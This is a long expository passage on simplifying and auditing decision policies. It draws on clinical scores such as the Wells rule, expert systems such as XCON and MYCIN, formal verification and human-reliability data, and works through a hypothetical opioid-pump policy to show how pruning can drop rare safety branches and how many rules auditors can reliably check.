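The simplified PESI changed both the items and the weights, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. The simplified Wells score keeps all seven items, so it better isolates the effect of changing the weights. The original Wells score gives 3 points each for signs of a clot in the leg and for the judgment that a lung clot is the most likely diagnosis. It gives 1.5 points each for a fast heart rate, recent surgery or immobility, and an earlier clot, and 1 point each for coughing up blood and for cancer. A lung clot is rated "unlikely" at 4 points or less.

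In *Further validation and simplification of the Wells clinical decision rule*, Gibson, Sohne and colleagues (2008) gave every item one point and called a clot unlikely in patients who scored one or less. Among about 3,300 Dutch patients, the area under the curve fell only from 0.744 to 0.736 (p = 0.07). A version that gave two points each to the two strongest items and one to each of the others had the same area as the original, 0.744.

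Precise weights add little here, partly because the original estimates were not very precise. All seven items predicted clots less strongly in the Dutch patients than in the original study. The odds ratio for a fast heart rate, for example, fell from 3.0 to 1.8. Chance alone would move all seven in the same direction only about once in 64 tries. The original study probably overestimated how much each item matters, as has happened with other clinical rules.

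There is also a mathematical reason. If n inputs are independent and vary equally, the correlation between a score with weights w and one that simply counts the inputs is

r = Σw / √(n Σw²)

For the seven Wells weights this gives 12.5/√(7 × 26.75), or about 0.91. The real items don't meet these assumptions exactly, but the formula shows why a simple count can come close to the weighted score. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued more generally that experts are good at choosing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them, so a model that adds up the right facts with equal weights often predicts well.

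Equal weights work badly when one input should outweigh all the others. If one of seven weights is 10 and the rest are 1, the same formula gives only 0.59. Safety conditions often need to outweigh everything else. For example, slow breathing must stop the pump however severe the pain is, so an engineer who replaced the pump's rules with a count of warning signs would lose the most important rule.

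Researchers have since written programs that learn small whole-number weights directly from data, often with a limit on how many inputs can have a weight. This avoids errors caused by rounding the weights afterward. Suppose three findings have weights of 1.4 each and the cutoff is 4. A patient with all three scores 4.2, which is above the cutoff, but rounding each weight to 1 lowers the score to 3, which is below it. A program that chooses the weights and the cutoff together can set the cutoff at 3.

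Gibson and colleagues also changed the cutoff, which made the simplified Wells rule stricter about rating a clot unlikely. Seven yes-or-no items can combine in 128 ways. The original rule rates a clot unlikely in 31 of them, while the simplified rule does so in only eight, all among the 31. For example, a cancer patient whose doctor thinks a clot is the most likely diagnosis gets 4 points on the original rule, which is "unlikely", but 2 on the simplified rule, which is "likely".

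In practice, simplifying the rule leads to few extra scans. *PE* (2017), from the physicians' digest JournalFeed, reports a comparison of the two versions in 7,268 patients from six studies, by a team that included two of the simplified rule's developers. Doctors could rule out a clot without a scan in 33% of patients using the original and 30% using the simplified version. Of the patients cleared, 0.9% under the original and 0.8% under the simplified version turned out to have a clot within three months.

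With either version, a patient must also have a normal result on a D-dimer test, a blood test for clots, to be cleared. This second check can catch some of the score's mistakes. A policy that runs a machine may have no second check, and then the same loss of accuracy would matter more.

### Three questions in place of a score

A fast-and-frugal tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions that a reader can trace without adding anything up. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes it as the result of radically pruning a full tree. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, a full tree has over a million leaves, while a fast-and-frugal tree that tests each input once has 21.

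In the best-known medical example, described in *The power of simplicity*, doctors at a Michigan hospital sent about 90% of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit, partly because they feared lawsuits. Only about 25% had a heart problem that required it. One proposed solution was the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, a chart of some 50 probabilities with a formula for a pocket calculator. It allocated patients better than the doctors did, but the doctors disliked using a tool they did not understand.

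Two researchers then designed a tree to replace it. The tree checks whether the electrocardiogram shows a particular change, whether chest pain is the chief complaint, and whether any of five other findings is present. These three checks cover seven findings, about as many as the seven variables that Hagen (1997) reports for the original instrument in *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*. If each finding were checked separately, the tree would have a depth of 7 and eight leaves. The simplification therefore removes the probabilities but keeps most of the facts. It also treats a patient with one of the five other findings the same as a patient with all five.

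The evidence from the hospital itself concerns the chart rather than the tree. *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (Green and Mehr, 1997) reports a trial in which, in alternate weeks, junior doctors were given cards with the probabilities. The cards made no difference to admissions. But admissions had already fallen at least six months before the trial, after a talk that described the instrument. The odds of admission fell to about a sixth of what they had been, so if 90% of patients went to the unit before the talk, about 60% would have gone afterwards.

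The doctors matched the instrument's best sensitivity and specificity whether or not they had the cards. Green and Mehr suggest that learning about the instrument had focused the doctors on the right facts, which fits Dawes's argument. Hagen points out that the doctors also got informal feedback on their decisions over many months, so the talk may not fully explain the result. The result suggests that people can do without exact probabilities once they know what to look for. It doesn't measure how accurate the three questions are.

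### The branch that prevents an accident

The shortened medical scores mostly erred on the side of caution because their developers chose cutoffs that would miss few sick patients. A program that prunes a policy based on average return has no such safeguard. It removes whatever contributes least to that average, which may include a branch that prevents a rare accident.

Suppose a larger version of the pump's policy makes one decision a minute, and engineers test it in simulated runs of 200 decisions. The policy's average return is 200 points per run, with a spread of 100 between runs. One branch stops the pump for a combination of readings that comes up once in 10,000 decisions. If that branch is removed, the patient stops breathing when those readings occur, and the run loses 200 points.

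The combination comes up in about 2% of runs, so removing the branch lowers the average return by 4 points, from 200 to 196. With a 5% tolerance, Ringer and Tokic's rule would allow a loss of 10 points, so it would permit the cut. The branch would also be among the first candidates for removal, because the policy would use it about twice in 100 test runs.

The engineers probably wouldn't notice the loss either. An average over 100 runs has a standard error of 10 points, which is too large to detect a difference of 4. To make that difference twice its standard error, they would need about 5,000 runs with the branch and 5,000 without it.

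A hospital with 20 such pumps makes 28,800 decisions a day, so the combination would come up almost three times a day.

A larger penalty for accidents only partly solves the problem. If the penalty were 20,000 points, a single accident would lower the average enough for the program to reject the cut. But there is a 67% chance that the combination never comes up in a test of 20 runs, and then the size of the penalty makes no difference. Ringer and Tokic recognize that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so they check the return after each cut. This check protects a branch only if the test runs include the cases it handles and the loss exceeds the tolerance.

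Growing a small tree from the start has the same weakness. Roth and colleagues' method begins with a single leaf and adds a test only if the expected gain in reward passes a threshold. The threshold falls slowly while the tree stays the same and returns to its starting value after each new test. On a robot navigation task, the method's trees had about a tenth as many nodes as those from an older method and earned more reward. But the method multiplies each gain by how often the policy reaches that part of the tree, so a test that saves 200 points once in 10,000 decisions would count as a gain of 0.02.

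The remedy is to decide which branches to protect before cutting anything. People who know the hazards can list the situations in which a wrong action would cause serious harm, and the program can be set to keep the leaves that handle them. It can score each remaining branch by multiplying how often the policy uses it by the worst loss a wrong action there could cause, then cut the lowest scores first. A branch used 500 times, with at most 0.1 points at stake each time, would score 50. A branch used once, with 200 points at stake, would score 200 and be cut later. The distillation method of Bastani and colleagues similarly gives more weight, when fitting the tree, to situations where a wrong action could cause a larger loss.

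Protecting a leaf also preserves every test on the path to it, so protecting many leaves can keep the tree large. It may be simpler to move the safety conditions from the tree to a short rule list that the machine checks first. If the pump's policy began with "if oxygen is below 90%, stop", no cut to the tree could remove that protection. But the pump would then also stop for some patients whose dose it now holds or raises, and the engineers would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

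The shortened policy also needs to be tested on the rare cases. Engineers can start the simulator in the dangerous combination instead of waiting for it to come up. A hundred such starts test the branch as many times as a million ordinary decisions would. Engineers should count accidents separately from the return, so that better pain relief in ordinary cases can't offset a death in the results.

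Even a hundred starts without an accident would be too few for this hospital. They would give 95% confidence only that the policy fails in less than about 3% of such cases. The combination would occur about 1,050 times a year across the 20 pumps, so a failure rate just under 3% could mean an accident about every 12 days. To rule out more than one accident a year with the same confidence, the engineers would need about 3,150 starts without an accident.

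## Auditing a policy that is too large to read whole

Some policies stay too large to read even after pruning. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers had this problem with expert systems, which apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections, had about 450 rules. R1, later called XCON, had thousands, and the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation relied on it to check customers' orders.

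### What happened to large rule bases

R1 was a rule-based program that worked out which parts were missing from an order for a VAX computer, which typically had about 90 components, and how everything fitted together. McDermott reported in *R1* (1980) that Digital's manufacturing division was already using the program regularly. According to Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik's *Expert Systems* (1986), it then grew from roughly 750 rules to about 3,500, with more than 50 person-years of work. About half of the added rules improved how it did its existing job, 35% covered new types of computer, and 15% covered new tasks such as laying out cables. A rule base can therefore grow a great deal even if its job stays the same.

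Soloway (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reports that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and Digital designed a new rule language to make its successor easier to maintain. Wright (1993) writes that the most serious drawback to appear once R1, as XCON was first called, was in use was the effort of keeping its rules current, consistent and valid.

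At that rate of change, reading every rule once would not have been enough. An auditor who spent ten minutes on each of the 6,200 rules would have needed about 26 working weeks for one pass, and about a quarter of the rules would have changed by the end. Checking every pair of rules would have required more than 19 million comparisons.

These reports describe how hard the rules were to change, which is only indirect evidence of how well anyone understood them. They do show that a rule base of this size can be useful. Bobrow and colleagues report that XCON configured over 97% of the orders for VAX-11 computers. A team sorted the problems users reported into categories, such as wrong part descriptions and missing rules, and each category of real error had a person responsible for fixing it. Relying on users to find errors works for computer orders, where a mistake usually means waiting for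 a missing part, but not for a hospital pump, where a fault could harm a patient.

MYCIN ran into trouble at a much smaller size. Its experts could easily examine and criticize single rules, according to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*. The builders assumed that an expert could also add a rule without looking at the others. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter from their book on the project, explains why they had to qualify this assumption. Each rule gave its conclusion a certainty factor, a number for the strength of the evidence, and some experts found it hard to choose one without seeing similar rules. Sometimes they also needed to know how the program would use the new rule. *Learning as Knowledge Integration* (Murray, 1995) describes the same difficulty more generally, noting that new and existing knowledge can interact in subtle and surprising ways.

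The builders dealt with this partly by testing. They kept a library of old cases, reran many of them overnight after changing the rules, and recorded every difference in the program's advice. An auditor can do the same with each new version of a policy and read only the cases where the action changed. But a change that affects none of the stored cases will go unnoticed.

A note on each rule's origin would also help. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's final chapter, points out that MYCIN's rules all had the same form, whether they stated a definition, a known cause or a chance association. The builders came to believe that separating these kinds of knowledge would make a rule base easier to maintain and understand. An auditor who reads "if oxygen is below 90%, stop" would want to know whether a doctor required the rule or a training program found it in the data.

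### Splitting the policy into modules

Dividing a policy into modules can reduce the number of rule pairs an auditor has to compare. A set of 400 rules has 79,800 pairs. If engineers split it into 20 modules of 20 rules, only 3,800 of those pairs are within a module. The auditor can skip the other 76,000 only if rules in different modules cannot affect each other.

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, describe a program that took advantage of such a division. It checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a system that advised doctors on cancer treatment, and worked in four steps:

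1. Group the rules that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one treatment plan.
2. Find all the facts that the rules in a group depend on.
3. List every combination of those facts in a table, with the conclusion each rule gives.
4. Mark the combinations for which the rules conflict, repeat each other or give no answer.

In one example, the dose of a drug depended on three facts, which gave eight combinations. The program found one conflict, one redundant pair of rules and two combinations that no rule covered. The doctors and engineers found these tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules. Later programs made similar checks. The one in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* also looked for rules that refer to each other in a circle.

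The program could not check whether a dose was medically right. Not every gap it found was a mistake, either. Suwa and colleagues note that a table of all combinations may include pregnant men, for whom nobody needs a rule. Checking one group of rules at a time can't show what happens when an error in one group passes a wrong fact to another.

The pump's policy could have a safety module, which stops the pump when the patient's breathing is slow or oxygen is low, and a pain module, which raises or holds the dose. If the safety module always takes priority, an auditor can confirm without reading the pain rules that the pump stops when oxygen is low. The pump can still raise the dose of a patient who is short of oxygen if the priority is unclear, even when each module is correct on its own.

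Modules can also interact through the patient. Suppose the hospital adds a machine that supplies more oxygen whenever saturation falls below 92%. Opioids can slow a patient's breathing while the extra oxygen keeps saturation above 90%, so the pump's oxygen rule never applies. The pump would keep giving the drug until breathing fell below 10 breaths a minute. Neither machine has a faulty rule and the two share no code, so an auditor would have to consider how each machine changes the readings the other receives.

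### Searching instead of reading

Interactive displays let an auditor look up part of a policy, such as all the rules that raise the dose. Doctors may want this help even with fairly small policies. Wlodyka, Mlynarski and colleagues report in *Visualization of Decision Rules* that sets of rules from medical records became very difficult to analyze and manage beyond 20 to 50 rules, especially when the rules had more conditions. They were describing their experience and did not measure a limit. They asked three cardiologists and a nurse to judge two kinds of display, and recommend tree diagrams for up to 100 rules and a grid for more. But the largest rule set they describe had 70 rules, so their recommendation for larger sets has little support.

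Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, tested a more elaborate display called SuRE. It draws rules as a tree, with all conditions on the same input in one column, and lets users filter the rules by input, value or outcome. After some training, 24 students with machine learning experience used the tree to answer ten questions about a model that predicts loan defaults. The questions involved either interpreting a rule or finding one that matched a description. Of their 240 answers, 233 were correct.

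Finding a rule that someone has described is easier than deciding what to look for. Yuan and colleagues therefore also watched seven data specialists from a bank explore the same loan model freely, in sessions of 90 to 120 minutes. The specialists almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at a time, though the display included longer rules. Of the 53 questions the researchers categorized, only three were about what causes the model's errors. Six were about what would happen with a different threshold, which SuRE could not answer.

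An auditor can find the pump's fault by searching on only two conditions, if they are the right two. An auditor who searched for patients with severe pain and low oxygen would see that the pump sometimes raises their dose. With 20 inputs, though, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. An auditor might check all the pairs in a few days, but would probably miss a fault that appears only when three or more readings coincide.

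Yuan and colleagues don't know whether the specialists had reached a limit of human reasoning or just found short questions more useful. Specialists who knew about lending came with hunches and used the display to test them, while the others tended to follow whatever stood out on the screen. An auditor of the pump should probably start with a list of dangerous situations and look each one up.

### Checking random cases

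An auditor can also skip the rules and judge a random sample of the policy's decisions. Suppose the policy acts wrongly in a share p of all cases. The chance that n independent random cases contain no fault is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the fault rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table assumes that judging a case takes 18 seconds, the average time people needed to trace one in the animal survey.

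| Cases checked without finding a fault | Upper limit on the fault rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 15 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 150 hours |

Suwa and colleagues warn that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a rule base is free of errors. If a hospital's 20 pumps make 28,800 decisions a day, a fault rate of 0.01% would mean almost three wrong decisions a day. Under the formula, the auditor would need about 31.5 million random cases without a fault to show with 95% confidence that the pumps make at most one wrong decision a year.

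The limit also assumes that the auditor notices every wrong action. If the auditor notices only a share s of them, the limit rises to

p ≈ 3/(s × n)

People found the right answer 72.8% of the time when they searched small decision trees for unusual cases. An auditor who noticed faults at that rate and found none in 3,000 cases could claim only that the fault rate is below 0.14%, instead of below 0.1%.

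The cases must also be independent and come from the conditions in which the system will work. Three hundred decisions from one patient's afternoon are mostly near copies of each other and reveal little about other patients.

Checking one case from every leaf keeps common situations from filling the whole sample. For a policy with 1,024 leaves, an auditor would need to check 1,024 cases, which would take about five hours at 18 seconds each. But a leaf can be right for some of its cases and wrong for others. The pump's "raise" leaf covers patients with good oxygen and patients with low oxygen, so checking a single case from it could easily miss the fault.

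### Language models as readers

A language model can read far more rules and judge far more cases than a person. Researchers already use language models in place of people in some tests of explanations. Kohler and colleagues mention a proposal to score programmatic policies by having a language model explain them, but they considered this too slow for their large experiment.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use the explanations they receive. Four small open models had to predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that labels biographies by profession. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was right on half of them. A model that ignored the classifier and always gave the true label would therefore score 50%.

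With no explanation and no examples of the classifier's output, the language models scored above 70% on several sets of texts. To do this, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts misled both. Explanations raised the scores of three of the four models only slightly. One explanation listed words such as "professor" and "faculty" as signs that a person was not a dentist, and another listed "dentistry" and "teeth" as signs that a person was one. The average score was the same with either explanation. Explicitly telling the language model to simulate the classifier generally lowered its score.

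Poché and colleagues conclude that the language models relied mainly on prior knowledge of the task, though they note that this doesn't prove the explanations went unused. With the class names hidden, the best-scoring explanation revealed only which hidden label stood for which class, not how the classifier worked.

These were small models reading explanations of text classifiers, so the results may not apply to stronger models that read complete rules. But the same shortcut would be dangerous in an audit. A language model asked what the pump does for a patient with a pain score of 8 and oxygen at 86% might answer "stop" because that is sensible medicine, even though the written policy raises the dose. A reader who relies on general knowledge will miss the cases where the policy departs from good practice, which are the ones an audit has to find.

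A safer method is to have an ordinary program compute what the pump does and ask the language model only what the pump should do. The model can answer without seeing the rules, and a person can then review the cases where the two actions differ. The model's medical knowledge helps here, as the doctors' knowledge did with the asthma rule. A fault found this way is also easy to confirm, because anyone can run the policy on the patient in question.

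A comparison that finds no faults is much weaker evidence. A language model that doesn't know a particular drug interaction may overlook it in all 30,000 cases. The share s in the formula is then zero for that fault, and a larger sample doesn't help. Planting several kinds of faults can show what a model misses, as it can with human auditors. Poché and colleagues similarly recommend testing with extra cases in which the classifier is wrong.

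### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification can cover every possible input. The auditor states a property, such as "the pump never raises the dose when oxygen is below 90%", and a program searches for an input that violates it. If the program shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property. Bastani and colleagues gave verification as a main reason for distilling networks into trees, and proved that one of their trees never loses a toy version of Pong.

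For a decision tree whose tests each compare one input with a threshold, the search is simple:

1. Find every leaf with the forbidden action, here "raise".
2. Collect the conditions on the path to that leaf and add "oxygen is below 90%".
3. For each input, compare the highest lower limit with the lowest upper limit. If they leave no possible value for some input, no patient can reach that leaf while violating the property.
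4. If every input has a possible value, combine these values into an example of a violation.

The pump's tree has one "raise" leaf, which requires a breathing rate of 10 or more, no recent rise and a pain score above 6. Oxygen below 90% doesn't contradict any of these conditions, so the program might return a patient with a breathing rate of 14, no recent rise, a pain score of 8 and oxygen at 86%. The property is false, and the auditor has a case to show the engineers. If they move rule 4 to second place, the path to "raise" also requires oxygen of 90% or more. This contradicts the added condition that oxygen is below 90%, so the program proves the property.

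A computer can check every path of a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves almost instantly, and doubling the number of leaves only a little more than doubles the work. Neural networks are much harder to verify. Kohler and colleagues cite a finding that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and the times they measured for small networks fit this pattern. They did not measure verification times for trees, which require different software.

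A proof about one decision can't rule out harm that builds up over many decisions. The proof for toy Pong covers a whole game because the program also had an exact description of how the ball moves. To prove that a patient's breathing never falls below 8 breaths a minute, a program would need equations for how the patient responds to the drug, and the proof would hold only where those equations were accurate. Even the oxygen property covers only the reading that reaches the pump, so if the sensor shows 94% when the true value is 86%, the pump may raise the dose without violating the property. If a neural network runs the pump, a proof about the tree that imitates it doesn't apply to the network.

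Choosing which properties to check is harder than checking them. Kohler and colleagues describe designing queries that cover all risks as an open problem. One of their example queries is whether a spacecraft near the ground ever pushes itself downward. For their measurements, they generated 500 random queries per task, which is reasonable for timing software but would be a poor way to look for danger. A random query about the pump might cover patients with a pain score between 2 and 3 and miss low oxygen.

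A property can also be true for the wrong reason. A pump that always holds the dose never raises it for a patient with low oxygen, but it doesn't treat pain either. The steel-mill controller that met its specifications but stalled had a similar problem. An auditor should therefore pair each prohibition with something the policy has to do. A pump that always holds would fail a requirement such as "raise the dose if pain is above 6, breathing and oxygen are normal, and the dose has not risen in the last 15 minutes".

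Some properties can be written without medical knowledge, such as the requirement that every situation has exactly one action. Others can come from past accidents, the manufacturer's warnings or a language model's suggestions, as long as someone who knows the hazards reviews them. The review is manageable because 30 one-line properties are much easier to read than 1,024 leaves.

With such a list, an auditor can be confident that a pump policy with 1,024 leaves never raises the dose at a low oxygen reading, even if nobody can describe the whole policy. That confidence covers only the listed properties. If no property on the list covers patients with kidney failure, who clear some opioids slowly, the auditor has to rely on sampling, and 3,000 clean cases drawn from all patients may include very few of them.

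## Calculating the limit for a particular audit

Even with proofs and random sampling, someone usually has to read some of the rules, whether that means the whole policy or only its safety module. A hospital can estimate how many rules its own auditors can handle in four steps:

1. Name the job the auditors have to do.
2. Set the acceptable chance of a missed fault and the number of hours available.
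3. Test the auditors on a similar policy, recording how many faults they miss and how long they take.
4. Calculate the largest policy that meets the error target and the largest that fits the hours. The smaller number is the limit.

An auditor who traces decisions will make more mistakes the more decisions there are in the log, but the size of the policy hardly matters if its paths are short. When the task is to find faults, mistakes increase with the number of rules instead. The calculations below are for finding faults, so they count rules.

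### How mistakes and minutes add up

If an auditor misjudges each rule with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of judging all n rules correctly is

(1 − e)^n

The table uses a 5% chance that a reader misjudges a rule. With two independent readers, a rule counts as an error only if both misjudge it, which happens 0.25% of the time. The last column allows one minute to compare each pair of rules.

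| Rules | One reader gets all right | At least one of two independent readers gets each rule right | Time to compare all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 98% | 45 minutes |
| 30 | 21% | 93% | 7.25 hours |
| 100 | 0.6% | 78% | 82.5 hours |

Solving the formula for n gives the largest policy for a tolerated chance of error α:

n = ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − e)

With e at 5% and α at 10%, the limit is two rules. This standard is too strict for most audits because it treats a false alarm as seriously as a missed fault. If an auditor objects to a sound rule, the engineers lose some time explaining it, but no patient is harmed.

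A more useful calculation counts only missed faults. If a share f of the rules is faulty and the auditor misses a share m of the faulty ones, the chance of missing at least one fault is

1 − (1 − f × m)^n

The limit is then ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − f × m), or roughly α / (f × m) when α and f × m are small. If one rule in 20 is faulty and the auditor misses one fault in ten, the limit for the same α is 21 rules.

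On the time side, suppose a reader needs r minutes to judge each rule on its own and t minutes to compare each pair. The total is

r × n + t × n(n − 1)/2

Doubling the number of rules roughly doubles the first part and quadruples the second. An auditor who hurries can check more rules but will probably miss more faults, so the hospital should measure speed and missed faults in the same test.

### How often checkers miss an error

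Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants have long needed estimates of how often people miss each other's mistakes. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, give these:

| Type of check | Chance of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a written list or procedure | 10% |
| Routine check without one | 20% |
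| Special one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 5% |
| Hands-on check, such as taking a measurement | 1% |

The figures are uncertain, and the range for the first is 5% to 50%. Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from studies of factory inspectors and their own experience in weapons production. Those inspectors caught between 30% and 90% of defects. They tended to do worse when defects were rare, the work was passive or they had to look for several kinds of defect. The faults in a policy audit are usually rare and of several kinds.

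The estimates also assume that the checker can see errors directly. A checker can look at a valve and see whether it is open, but an auditor has to work out when a rule applies and whether its action is safe. Auditors therefore probably miss more than 10% of errors.

The handbook also estimates that inspectors overlook 10% of wrong items if they look at several and then check them all off, but only 1% if they check off each one as they look at it. An auditor should likewise record a verdict on each rule before reading the next.

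The tracing experiments tested whether people could follow rules, so they can't be used to estimate the miss rate for harmful rules. The robot experiments asked people to judge whether rules were sound, but about half of their rule sets were faulty, far more than an auditor would expect in a finished policy.

### What a second reader adds

A second reader helps only by catching faults the first one missed. If the two tend to miss the same faults, the gain is much smaller than the gain calculated for independent readers. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives formulas for the chance that a second person fails once the first has failed, where P is the second person's usual error rate.

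- Low dependence: (1 + 19P)/20
- Moderate dependence: (1 + 6P)/7
- High dependence: (1 + P)/2

The table applies them to two readers who each misjudge 5% of rules.

| Dependence | Chance that the second reader repeats the first one's mistake | Chance that no mistake gets past both in 100 rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 78% |
| Low | 10% | 61% |
| Moderate | 19% | 39% |
| High | 53% | 7% |
| Complete | 100% | 0.6% |

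Choosing a level of dependence requires judgment. In a worked example from 1983, the NRC assumed high dependence between two control-room operators because one was busy giving instructions by telephone and would mostly rely on the other. It estimated that the operator on the telephone would catch about half of the other's errors.

Readers who work separately can still miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose nobody misses the easier half of the faults, and each reader misses 40% of the harder half. Each reader then misses 20% of all faults. If every fault were equally hard to see, two readers would both miss the same 4% of faults (20% × 20%). Here they both miss 16% of the harder half (40% × 40%), which is 8% of all faults.

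Shared beliefs have a similar effect. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) distinguishes slips, which people make despite understanding the situation, from mistakes caused by misunderstanding it. A misunderstanding makes the next error more likely until new information corrects it, but a slip doesn't. An auditor who misreads 90 as 80 has made a slip, which a colleague probably won't repeat. But if both auditors believe that the pump always stops when oxygen is low, both may approve rule 3.

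The way an organization arranges its checks can make this worse. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) found that two-person checks in work for a British nuclear operator had become habitual, that staff relied on each other to spot errors, and that some were reluctant to question a superior. Watson and Sides recommend separating independent checks in time and place and basing them on different sources of information. For the pump, one auditor could read the rules in order while the other starts from a list of dangerous patients, and neither should see the other's notes until both have finished. Watson and Sides also say the evidence for human checks in general is weak.

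Evidence from software is discouraging too. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) studied 88 inspections of a compiler that professional developers were writing for a telephone system. They randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each team, and one or two teams to each piece of code. Neither more reviewers nor a second team significantly increased the number of defects found in a given amount of code, though a study of this size could have failed to detect a moderate benefit. We also can't calculate a miss rate from the experiment, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained.

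### A 24-rule policy and 16 hours

Suppose the hospital has 16 hours of auditors' time to check a version of the pump's policy with 24 rules, written as a rule list. It will accept a 10% chance of missing a fault. Based on earlier versions, it expects one rule in 20 to be faulty. Two auditors share the hours equally, and each misses 20% of faults. The hospital assumes high dependence between them, as Swain and Guttmann advise for people who check the same work.

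Each auditor takes five minutes to judge a rule on its own and one minute to compare a pair. The 24 rules take 120 minutes and the 276 pairs take 276 minutes, for a total of 396 minutes. The hospital also plants three faults in the policy to test the auditors. The auditors must later read the three original rules and compare them with the rest, which takes another 81 minutes and brings the total to 477. Each auditor has 480 minutes. With 25 rules the total would be 509 minutes, so the limit set by time is 24 rules.

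The error calculation is less favorable. Both auditors miss a fault with probability 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, and the chance that a given rule is faulty and gets past both is 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.006. Over 24 rules, the chance of missing at least one fault is

1 − 0.994^24 ≈ 13%

That is much lower than the 71% chance of leaving at least one fault without an audit, but it is above the hospital's 10% target. The largest policy that meets the target has 17 rules. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

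| Assumption changed | Chance of missing a fault in 24 rules | Error limit | Time limit | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 17 | 24 | 17 |
| Each auditor misses 10% | 6% | 38 | 24 | 24 |
| Each auditor misses 40% | 29% | 7 | 24 | 7 |
| Moderate dependence | 7% | 33 | 24 | 24 |
| No dependence | 5% | 52 | 24 | 24 |
| One auditor with all 16 hours | 21% | 10 | 36 | 10 |
| Three auditors share the 16 hours | 13% | 17 | 18 | 17 |
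| Two auditors with 32 hours in total | 13% | 17 | 36 | 17 |

Making the auditors independent raises the error limit the most, from 17 rules to 52, but few pairs of auditors are likely to be fully independent. Halving their miss rate raises it to 38, and making them only moderately dependent raises it to 33. Any one of these changes would raise the error limit enough to cover the 24-rule policy. Time would then be the limiting factor, and extra hours would help.

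Hiring a third auditor is a poor use of the same 16 hours. Swain and Guttmann give no credit for more than two checkers, so the error limit stays at 17 while the time limit falls to 18. Kelly and Boring's formulas raise the error limit to 29 if the third auditor also has high dependence on the others, but the three would still not have time to read 24 rules.

The expected number of faults matters as much as the miss rate. If only one rule in 40 were faulty, the error limit would be 35 instead of 17. The hospital could therefore have a program find gaps and contradictions first, leaving fewer faults for the auditors.

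If the hospital used the 2.4% error rate for tracing in the animal survey as the auditors' miss rate, it would calculate an error limit of 171 rules, which is far too high. Even the limit of 52 in the table is correct only if the auditors would still miss just 20% of faults in a policy that size. They could well miss more, because they would have to compare each rule with 51 others instead of 23. A miss rate measured on 24 rules is therefore a poor basis for approving an audit of 100.

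### Planting faults to test the auditors

To measure the miss rate, an engineer who is not one of the auditors plants faults in a copy of the policy and keeps a list of them. The engineer should vary the faults, and could change a threshold, delete a condition, swap two actions or move a safety rule further down the list. Some faults should be visible only when the auditor compares two rules, like the fault in the pump's rule 3. After the test, a program can compare the restored policy with the original to check that no planted fault remains.

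Planting three faults is only a rough check. An auditor who normally misses 20% of faults would catch all three about half the time, and would miss two or more about 10% of the time. Missing two is a reason to test the auditor further, but missing one is not.

Even 20 planted faults leave a lot of uncertainty. If an auditor misses four of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 6% to 44%. With two such auditors, the error limit in the example could be anywhere from 6 to 69 rules. Ten misses out of 50 would narrow that range to between 9 and 38 rules. A policy of 24 rules can't hold 50 planted faults, so the hospital would have to collect results over several audits or use practice policies. Planting many faults at once would also make them more common than in a real audit, which might lead auditors to catch more of them.

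Planted faults can also be used to measure how dependent the auditors' misses are, instead of guessing. Suppose two auditors check the same 50 planted faults and each misses ten, including six that both miss. The pair's miss rate is 6/50, or 12%, as in the example. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss only two of the same faults.

A method for proofreaders estimates how many errors remain without planting any. As Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* explains, if one reader finds A errors, another finds B, and C of these are the same, the total number is about

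A × B / C

The method assumes that the auditors work independently and that each has the same chance of noticing every fault. When that isn't true, the estimate can be too low. The two auditors above each find 40 faults, 36 of which are the same, so together they find 44. The formula gives a total of 1,600/36, or about 44.4, which suggests that they missed almost nothing, when they actually missed six.

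Porter and colleagues considered similar methods for their code inspections but rejected them, partly because reviewers often found completely different defects. When that happens, C is zero and the formula gives no answer.

### Signs that the auditors have passed their limit

A hospital can also look for warning signs during the audit, such as auditors disagreeing more as the policy grows. If they gave different verdicts on two of the first 12 rules and on six of the next 12, the hospital should find out why before the audit continues. The later rules may be vague, or the auditors may have lost track of how they interact with the earlier ones. Agreement is less informative, because the auditors also agree when they overlook the same fault.

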